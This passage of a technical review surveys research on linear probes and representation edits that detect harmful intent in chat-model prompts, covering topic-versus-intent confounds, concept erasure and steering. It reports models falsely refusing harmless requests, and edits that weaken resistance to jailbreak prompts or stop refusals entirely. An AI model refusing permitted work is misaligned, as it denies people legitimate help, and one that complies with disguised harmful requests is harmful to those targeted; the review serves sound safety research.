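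The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections of malicious prompts, and tested them on collections not used in training.

| Unseen collection | Correct label | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Benign | 79–95% |
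| HarmBench | Malicious | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | Malicious | 0–43% |

The probes misclassified most of the new malicious prompts as benign. Sentence form may partly explain this. AdvBench consists of direct instructions, as does much of Alpaca, so a probe that had learned to classify instructions as benign and questions as malicious would make this error. Probes on larger models did not do reliably better, nor did probes on representations from the first or middle layer.

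Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. Within the same collections, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. This shows that wording is enough to tell the collections apart, but not that the probes relied on it.

To test whether the probes respond to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned prompts are benign, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their form but not their harmless meaning. The table gives accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

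| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the format and phrasing of malicious prompts. They also found that the probes depended on trigger words. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes a similar error, in which a probe trained on benign and malicious prompts gave much the same classifications to malicious prompts and to harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

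The cleaned prompts are an imperfect test. GPT-4o was instructed to use replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some cleaned prompts were probably strange as a result, and paraphrasing may have helped partly by making them more ordinary. The paraphrase test also used only harmless text, so it can't show whether the probes would still detect a harmful request in a new format.

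When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers infer that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But the prompts came from the original collections, where a classifier that only counts words can also tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Testing the models on requests that share a topic but differ in intent would give stronger evidence.

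### Alarming words, dangerous topics and harmful intent

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports much better results from a similar method. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so final punctuation alone separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. After Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation, directions fitted on 100 prompts from each collection reached an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. On two malicious collections absent from training, the directions reached average AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 against either Alpaca or the safe XSTest prompts.

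Part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues may come from the choice of measure. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold, and thresholds transfer badly between datasets. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest and set a threshold at which they caught 90% of its unsafe prompts. At the same threshold, they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset, OR-Bench.

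Tsatsos also compared the probes with classifiers that saw only the text. On types of XSTest prompts left out of training, the probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier. XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, so the representations must contain more than a list of those words. On OR-Bench, however, the probes' AUROC was only 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, and they flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't.

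Good results on XSTest don't establish that a probe detects intent, because a probe that recognised only dangerous topics could also classify the Python prompt correctly. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) therefore used 450 pairs of requests, with both requests in each pair on the same topic. For example, one request might be to adapt a malicious program for unauthorised use, and the other to analyse the program for an authorised security investigation.

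Schwarz adapted Llorente-Saguer's method, again training on AdvBench and Alpaca, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench prompts. The results below cover five models. The matched requests are the 70 pairs in the main test.

| Measure | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| AUROC, AdvBench against safe XSTest prompts | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC, matched requests | 0.701–0.860 |
| Safe XSTest prompts blocked | 0–1% |
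| Harmful matched requests caught | 94–100% |
| Harmless matched requests blocked | 69–99% |

At these thresholds, the probes mostly detected dangerous topics. They almost never blocked harmless prompts that contained alarming words, but they blocked most legitimate requests about dangerous subjects. Choosing new thresholds from other matched pairs still left an average error rate of 23% to 33%. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same data, blocked at most 21% of the harmless matched requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

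The probes did pick up some information about intent, scoring the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. Word-count classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had AUROCs of only 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched requests, so the model's representations added information beyond what word counts provided. But when one threshold was used for all requests, differences between topics outweighed differences in intent.

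### Why the contrast set matters

A probe learns to tell apart two groups of prompts, called its contrast set. It works on a new test if whatever it learned also separates the new groups. *OpenSafeIntent* notes that separately collected prompts can differ in more than intent, since malicious ones may be more specific or technical and benign ones may be easier or raise fewer safety concerns. The same probe can therefore score well on one test and poorly on another.

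Suppose an engineer trains a probe on harmful requests about weapons and harmless requests about cooking. The training data then lacks harmless questions about weapons ("How should I store a hunting rifle?") and harmful ones about cooking ("How do I hide peanuts from my allergic flatmate?").

Suppose also that the model stores topic more strongly than intent. In (intent, topic) coordinates, harmful requests about weapons average (1, 3) and harmless ones about cooking average (−1, −3), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.6 in every direction. The difference between the averages is (2, 6), so a probe that uses this difference as its direction gives topic three times as much weight as intent.

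A balanced set has equal numbers of requests in all four cells. Harmful and harmless requests then have the same average topic value, so the difference between their averages is (2, 0), which has no topic component. In the table, each probe uses a threshold that catches 95% of harmful requests about weapons.

| Request | Position | Refused, weapons against cooking | Refused, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
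| Harmful, weapons | (1, 3) | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless, weapons | (−1, 3) | 72% | 5% |
| Harmful, cooking | (1, −3) | 0% | 95% |
| Harmless, cooking | (−1, −3) | 0% | 5% |

In practice, the first probe separates its own training groups perfectly. Among requests about weapons, though, its AUROC for intent is only 0.77, compared with 0.99 for the balanced probe. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in Schwarz's results. In the same example, the first probe also misses every harmful request about cooking, a failure that matched pairs on dangerous topics can't reveal.

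A sample of real traffic wouldn't remove the tilt. With the proportions in the 1,000 invented requests, the difference between the averages is about (2, 3.7), which leans 61 degrees from the intent axis towards topic. But this sample contains all four cells, so the engineer can correct the tilt by whitening the data, as LEACE does. Topic varies widely among requests with the same intent, so whitening gives it less weight, and the angle falls to about 6 degrees. Whitening wouldn't correct the tilt in the contrast between weapons and cooking, because there topic never varies among requests with the same intent.

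In that contrast the topic and intent labels also match perfectly, so β is 1. An eraser fitted to these data would have no basis for removing one and keeping the other. Unlike the data in the earlier examples of tilted probes, these data do not define which feature the engineer wants.

### What matched requests recover

Training on matched pairs instead of AdvBench and Alpaca removed most of the problem in Schwarz's experiments. On three models, probes trained on some pairs from the main set and tested on others reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995, with average error rates of 4% to 11%. The same probes scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. So the representations contained the distinction, but the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had used it poorly.

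However, word-count classifiers trained on the matched pairs also reached an AUROC of about 0.95, and adding the models' representations to text-only classifiers didn't improve them. Language models drafted the pairs and Schwarz reviewed them by hand, but the harmful and harmless requests may still have differed consistently in wording, for instance if one kind often asked to "deploy" something and the other to "analyse" it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Schwarz used to audit the pairs, judged that the two requests had the same topic 93% of the time but the same form only 72%. Some differences in wording are legitimate evidence of what the sender wants, so matching the wording too closely would also remove the difference in intent.

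A broader contrast set also helped. Schwarz fitted a whitened difference of averages on 3,008 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories, none of them from the matched pairs. With thresholds set on other requests from the same collection, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 16% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, it caught 81% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%. Some of the improvement may not be due to whitening and broader data, because this version also used different layers and a different way of combining tokens.

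Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set share a topic and format. They are an unsafe request, a harmless version of it with the sensitive target replaced, an unanswerable question, and an answerable version of that question. Probes on six models distinguished the unsafe requests from their harmless versions with 82% to 86% accuracy.

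These probes may have detected a coming refusal as well as harm. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused the unsafe and unanswerable prompts and answered the other two. The probes for unsafe requests also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy without retraining, although an unanswerable question, such as one about a fictional person, isn't harmful. Matching the topic therefore isn't enough to isolate harm if harm and refusal always occur together in the contrast set. Other work does find separate directions for harm and refusal.

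Tests of the models' own behaviour avoid some of these problems. Schwarz showed Qwen2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 matched pairs and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly for 144 pairs whichever request came first, while the probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca ranked 132 pairs correctly. The model could therefore make distinctions that this probe missed, but the comparison doesn't locate them in its representations.

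*SafeDepth* reports a small causal test on two matched requests, one for a tutorial on repairing authentication flaws and one for a tutorial on exploiting them. Replacing the harmless request's last-token representation at layer 16 with that of the harmful request made the model begin with refusal-like language, though it still addressed the harmless task. Substituting a random vector of the same length didn't have this effect. The representation evidently contained something about the harmful request that the model used, but a single pair can't establish whether this was intent or an early decision to refuse.

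### The missing test of topic erasure

Literature searches in December 2026 found no study that erased topic from a language model's representations and then measured intent with both frozen probes, trained before the edit, and fresh probes, trained after it. Simai and colleagues tested their erasure method, one of the newest, on gender, race and toxicity. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses LEACE to erase information about whether a prompt is political, which is a kind of topic but differs from the sender's intent.

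In the closest experiment, a diagnostic test, Schwarz deleted the directions that accounted for 90% of the variation among harmless reference requests, then trained a new probe for harm on what remained. The new probe's AUROC on the main matched set was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.38 on three models. This looks like a severe loss of information about intent, since the whitened probe fitted on the same reference collection without the deletion scored at least 0.945.

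However, the experiment is weak evidence about topic erasure. Harmless requests differ in style, length and purpose as well as topic, so the deleted directions probably contained much more than topic. Schwarz also trained the new probe on the reference collection rather than on matched pairs, so some of the loss may reflect poor transfer. The test did not include a frozen probe. Schwarz presents the projection as a diagnostic, not as a method to deploy.

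The example with weapons and cooking shows why a proper test needs both a frozen probe and a fresh one. Suppose an eraser sets every topic value to 0 and leaves intent untouched. The frozen probe, trained on weapons and cooking requests, relied on topic to push harmful requests above its threshold of 2.17. After the edit, their average score drops from 3.16 to 0.32, so the probe stops flagging anything. On its own, this result would suggest that the eraser had destroyed intent, but a fresh probe trained on intent labels still has an AUROC of 0.99. Testing only the fresh probe would miss that the existing filter no longer works.

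The researchers would also have to probe more than one summary of each prompt's representations before concluding that topic was gone. Llorente-Saguer deleted a harm direction found at the last token of each prompt. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for new probes at that position, but changed by at most 0.02 for new probes that used the largest value of each entry across all tokens. An eraser fitted to one summary could likewise leave the topic readable in another.

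## Editing chat models to stop them refusing harmless requests

Engineers have already edited working chat models to make them refuse fewer harmless requests. Most of these edits target refusal rather than topic, but they use the same projections and differences of averages as concept erasure, so their results give some idea of what a topic edit would do.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measured false refusals in four small open models before editing them. They gave the models harmless prompts that sound harmful, taken from PHTest and the hard part of OR-Bench, and counted the replies that contained a refusal.

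| Model | PHTest prompts refused | OR-Bench hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37% | 65% |

These prompts are meant to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer. False refusal rates also differ so much between the two columns that a rate means little without the name of the test. All four models date from 2024, and newer or larger ones may do better.

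A developer could retrain the model on better examples, but steering, which changes the model's representations while it runs, takes fewer resources. Goyal and Daumé needed only 256 training examples for steering. A developer can also adjust the strength of the edit or switch it off.

### When steering is erasure

The standard recipe for steering starts with a difference of means. An engineer runs the model on two sets of requests, for example some that it refuses and some that it answers, and averages the representations of each set at one layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector, which the engineer scales to length 1 and calls s. There are then two common ways to edit a representation h:

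addition: h ← h + αs

removal: h ← h − (h·s)s

In the first edit, addition, α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from refusing. Addition moves every representation by the same amount, so the averages of the two sets stay as far apart as before and a probe can still distinguish the sets. Removal is the projection used throughout concept erasure.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that steering by removal is a special case of LEACE. The proof assumes that the representations average to zero and are already whitened, so that μ = 0 and Σ is the identity matrix. LEACE's formula for a concept with two values then becomes

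r(x) = x − [(d·x) / (d·d)] × d = x − (x·s)s

since s is d scaled to length 1.

Real representations don't meet these conditions. Removal is then the single projection described by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, which still defeats linear probes on the data used to compute it but usually moves the vectors further than LEACE does. It also sets the component along s to zero instead of to its average, which can disturb the model's later layers if the model isn't retrained.

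Steering by removal has the same problem with the tilted direction because of its link to LEACE. If the refusals come from the filter in the invented data that reacts only to topic, the "refusal direction" is the tilted topic direction, so deleting it would remove some evidence of intent along with the refusals.

Gaintseva and colleagues also designed an edit that replaces one concept with another while accounting for the covariance of the representations. They used it to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. At the highest strength shown, their edit lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left scores for unrelated concepts, such as mathematics and politeness, at about 8.5 out of 10. Ordinary steering at the same strength did not reduce toxicity and lowered the scores for unrelated concepts to 3.1. The experiment didn't measure false refusals,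 but it suggests that some of the damage from cruder steering is avoidable.

Whitening does not always help. In *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025) deleted directions associated with harmful answers from the last layer of several models after whitening, and compared this with an existing method that doesn't whiten. They measured how often a harmful answer was more predictable to a model than a harmless one. For a Llama 3 model without chat training, the rate fell from 78% to 45% with whitening and to 58% without it. For a version of Llama 3 with its refusals disabled, the method without whitening did better (28% against 37% at best). On the Gemma 2 2B models, deleting five or more directions after whitening made even harmless answers very unpredictable, a sign that the edit had damaged the model's ability to write.

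### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

If a model stores its judgment of a request separately from its tendency to refuse, an edit could reduce refusals and leave the judgment intact. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao, Jing Huang and colleagues looked for both at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the request.

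The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Representations at the end of the request clustered by harmfulness, so a harmless request that the model would refuse lay among other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model answered or refused, so the same request lay among the refused ones.

The researchers then moved harmless requests along a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction. Either could make the model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represented. They therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Moving along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

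The second result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction may have kept the answer at "No" by making words that begin refusals more likely, whatever the model judged. The result for harmfulness doesn't have this problem, because the answer moved away from "No".

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the harmfulness test with mixed success. Moving along the harm direction changed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers. It changed 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers in one test, but none in a stricter test that matched vector lengths and included random directions for comparison.

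The harmfulness direction may also encode the topic of a request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that it varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. This would fit the results in the previous section, where probes blocked most legitimate requests about dangerous subjects. Still, a classifier based on Qwen2's clusters at the end of the request correctly labelled 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

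### Refusal and moral judgment

Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction for refusal with the direction for a broader judgment, whether the model approves or disapproves of an action. He took both directions from the token just before the model's reply. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Model | Cosine between refusal and judgment | Level that 95% of unrelated directions stay below |
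|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |

Similarity levels for unrelated directions are high because representations at this token vary mostly along 8 to 15 dimensions, which leaves little room for directions to differ. The two directions are no more alike than unrelated ones, although Qwen comes close to the limit.

Deleting the refusal direction gives stronger evidence. On OLMo, this cut the share of test requests refused from 25% to zero, while the score for moral judgment fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. On Llama, however, judgment accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, whereas deleting random directions left it at about 0.75. A small cosine therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit to refusal will leave moral judgment intact.

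To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson also wrote pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite outcomes, such as help with embezzling an employer's money and help with keeping honest records of it. The experiment replaced part of one request's representation, consisting of up to 16 directions associated with moral content, with the matching part from its partner. This shows how much that part contributes to refusal and to judgment.

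On OLMo, with 42 pairs, this replacement reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. The evidence for that difference is limited, because its confidence interval includes zero. Replacing a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the broader moral content added nothing. On Llama, replacing the moral directions reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal, which suggests that its refusals draw on much the same information as its judgments. Qwen fell in between, with 54% for refusal, but the sample was too small to determine which pattern it follows.

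### Why an edit to refusal can leave judgment alone

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an edit at the end of the prompt can't change what the model has already computed at the end of the request. If the evidence of harm is there, the edit leaves it intact and changes only how the model acts on it.

After the refusal direction was removed, OLMo still judged actions about as well as before, but it refused nothing in the test. This suggests that false refusals can be reduced without making a model worse at recognising harm, but also that recognising harm does little to prevent it from complying with harmful requests. An engineer who probed the edited model and found that intent was still readable couldn't tell from that whether the model would refuse to help someone kill a neighbour's dog.

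When a model reasons in writing before it replies, whether it refuses can depend closely on the judgment it writes. Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on seven harmless requests with an analysis that called the request harmful, and the model refused all seven. Changing a written judgment may therefore change refusals more reliably than changing a stored one, though seven requests is a very small sample.

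### An edit aimed only at false refusals

Goyal and Daumé compared five edits. Four of them add a vector to the model's representations:

- the difference of means described above
- the direction of a linear probe
- a vector trained directly to make the desired replies more likely
- a vector trained with a combination of the last two methods

The training examples contrast answering harmless requests with refusing them. The researchers also included refusals of harmful requests among the desired replies, so that the model would still refuse them.

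The fifth edit, partial orthogonalisation, is the closest of the five to topic erasure. It uses the average representations of three groups of requests:

false-refusal vector = alarming but harmless − ordinary harmless

true-refusal vector = harmful − ordinary harmless

The method subtracts from the false-refusal vector its component along the true-refusal vector, then projects the remainder out of every representation. If the alarming prompts are about dangerous topics, the false-refusal vector is the topic direction among harmless requests, which is one of the two directions that TC-LEACE deletes.

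The two-axis example shows why the subtraction helps. With intent and topic each coded as +1 or −1, the false-refusal vector is (0, 2) and the true-refusal vector is (2, 2). Subtracting the false-refusal vector's projection onto the true-refusal vector leaves (−1, 1).

| Request | Before (intent, topic) | After deleting topic | After partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the neighbour's dog | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
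| Painkillers that poison dogs | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Getting the grandmother's password | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Removing a wine stain | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Suppose the rest of the model refuses any request whose topic value is above 0.5, and nobody retrains it. Before the edit, it refuses both requests about dogs. If the engineer deletes topic, it refuses nothing. After partial orthogonalisation, it answers the dog owner and still refuses the plan to kill the dog, as the engineer wanted.

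But the dog owner's question and the message to the grandmother now have the same representation, so no later layer could answer one and refuse the other. A test whose harmful requests all concern dangerous topics would miss this, because the representations of those requests haven't changed. In a real model, intent probably also shows in other dimensions, so the two representations would not become identical.

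### Three tests of the edited models

Goyal and Daumé evaluated each edit in three ways. Efficacy is whether the model answers more of the harmless requests it used to refuse. Specificity is whether everything else stays the same, including the model's general abilities and its refusals of harmful requests. Robustness is whether the model still refuses harmful requests when someone words them to get past its safeguards. They tested robustness by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts from an existing collection.

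The results for partial orthogonalisation appear below. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that detects harmful content, and a higher score is better.

| Model | OR-Bench hard prompts answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 100% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% → 87% | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
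| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% → 92% | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35% → 55% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

Most edits did well on the first two tests. Every edit except the directly trained vector made all four models answer more of the harmless prompts in both collections. Those same edits caused no statistically significant loss in general knowledge or mathematics scores, while the directly trained vector cut Qwen's knowledge score from 62% to 33%. Most edits also left the models refusing plain harmful requests about as often as before. The largest drop in that safety score was 10 points, for the probe's direction on Llama 3.1 8B.

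All five edits weakened all four models against adversarial requests, by 5 to 30 points. The results were similar whether or not the training examples included refusals of harmful requests. A team that ran only the first two tests could release a model that looked more helpful and equally safe but was easier to misuse.

Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the models' representations. In a two-dimensional plot, harmful requests with adversarial wording lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, so an edit that pushes the model towards answering would affect them more. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 0, and that plain harmful requests score 3, harmless but alarming ones 0.8 and adversarial ones 0.5. Lowering every score by 1 ends the false refusals, and the model still refuses the plain harmful requests, but it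 now answers the adversarial ones. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the scores are invented and a two-dimensional plot can leave out much of the structure in the representations.

The size of the trade-off depends on the edit, however. On Llama 3.1 8B, partial orthogonalisation added 57 points to the share of OR-Bench prompts answered and lowered adversarial safety by 25 points. Using the probe's direction added only 32 points and lowered safety by 30. Another edit might do better than either. Goyal and Daumé suggest tuning edits on adversarial examples, but warn that this may not protect against new kinds. A developer could also keep a separate safety filter that doesn't use the edited representations.

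### Training a model so that linear edits work better

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Concept Concentration, a method that changes the model's training before editing it. They call an edit faithful if it removes harmful concepts completely and leaves harmless abilities alone. They argue that faithful edits are feasible when harmful concepts are linear, as LEACE assumes, but not in general. The ICML 2026 version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, keeps the same argument.

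They prove that any edit, linear or not, that makes the representation statistically independent of the label "harmful" changes the vectors more, in average squared distance, than replacing them all with one constant vector. The proof assumes only that the representation has finite variance and carries some information about the label.

The theorem is false as stated in the 2025 version. The proof wrongly assumes that an edited representation that is independent of the label must be constant once the label is known. For example, a representation could have two unrelated entries, one for harm and one for whether the request is in English or French, each coded as +1 or −1 with equal frequency. Setting the harm entry to 0 makes the representation independent of harm and keeps the language. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every vector with the average, (0, 0).

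The limit proved by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues implies that completely erasing a model's information about harm must also remove whatever it shares with information worth keeping. Retraining might reduce that overlap.

Concept Concentration tries to do this by rewriting the training replies. GPT-4o expanded each reply to include reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts involved, and a check for unsafe ones before the refusal or answer. Yang and colleagues trained two kinds of edit on 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful examples. ReFT learns a linear correction to a layer's representations, and LoFiT learns vectors to add inside the attention layers. They compared the results with the same edits trained on the original replies.

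| Model and edit | Jailbreak success, original replies | Jailbreak success, rewritten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ReFT | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoFiT | 40.0% | 16.9% |

These figures are averages over six kinds of jailbreak not used in training. After training on the rewritten replies, harmful requests without a jailbreak succeeded at most 2.7% of the time. Llama's average scores on mathematics and coding stayed about the same. False refusals also fell, with Qwen's rate on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest dropping from 32.8% to 21.2%. Rewriting the replies therefore reduced both false refusals and missed harm, which none of the five edits in Goyal and Daumé's study did once adversarial requests were counted.

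It is less clear that the improvement came from a simpler arrangement of harmful concepts inside the model. In Yang and colleagues' plots, harmful and helpful prompts separate more cleanly after the new training, but a model might refuse more accurately just because it reasons in writing about a request before replying. Training with LoFiT on a different set of reasoning-based replies, without the list of concepts, reduced jailbreak success to 17.1% on Llama and 18.6% on Qwen, which accounts for at least four fifths of the improvement.

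Their mathematical argument doesn't establish that nonlinear traces of harm have disappeared either. They analyze a simplified model with one output that predicts harm and another that determines whether the model refuses, and they assume that the representation varies about equally in every direction. Under these conditions, training aligns the covariance between representation and harm with the weights of the output that predicts harm. But for a yes-or-no label, this covariance is a single vector in any model, so the result only identifies that vector's direction.

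A direct test would apply the same simple projection to a model before and after the new training. Yang and colleagues tested two edits computed without training, but only on models that had not been trained on the rewritten replies. With Conditional Activation Steering, jailbreaks succeeded 40.5% of the time on Llama. Affine Concept Editing lowered the rate to 9.3%, but the model then solved only 7.3% of school mathematics problems, compared with about 55% with the trained edits. It is unknown whether Concept Concentration would have prevented that damage.

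The rewritten replies may also teach the model to judge requests by topic. Under the template for harmful requests, the model lists unsafe concepts, not the sender's aim, and refuses if it finds any. In one printed example, the listed concepts are insider trading, investment strategies and financial markets, which a student of law or economics might also ask about. The improvement on XSTest can't rule this out, because a model that recognises only dangerous topics can do well there. Matched requests like Schwarz's would be a fairer test.
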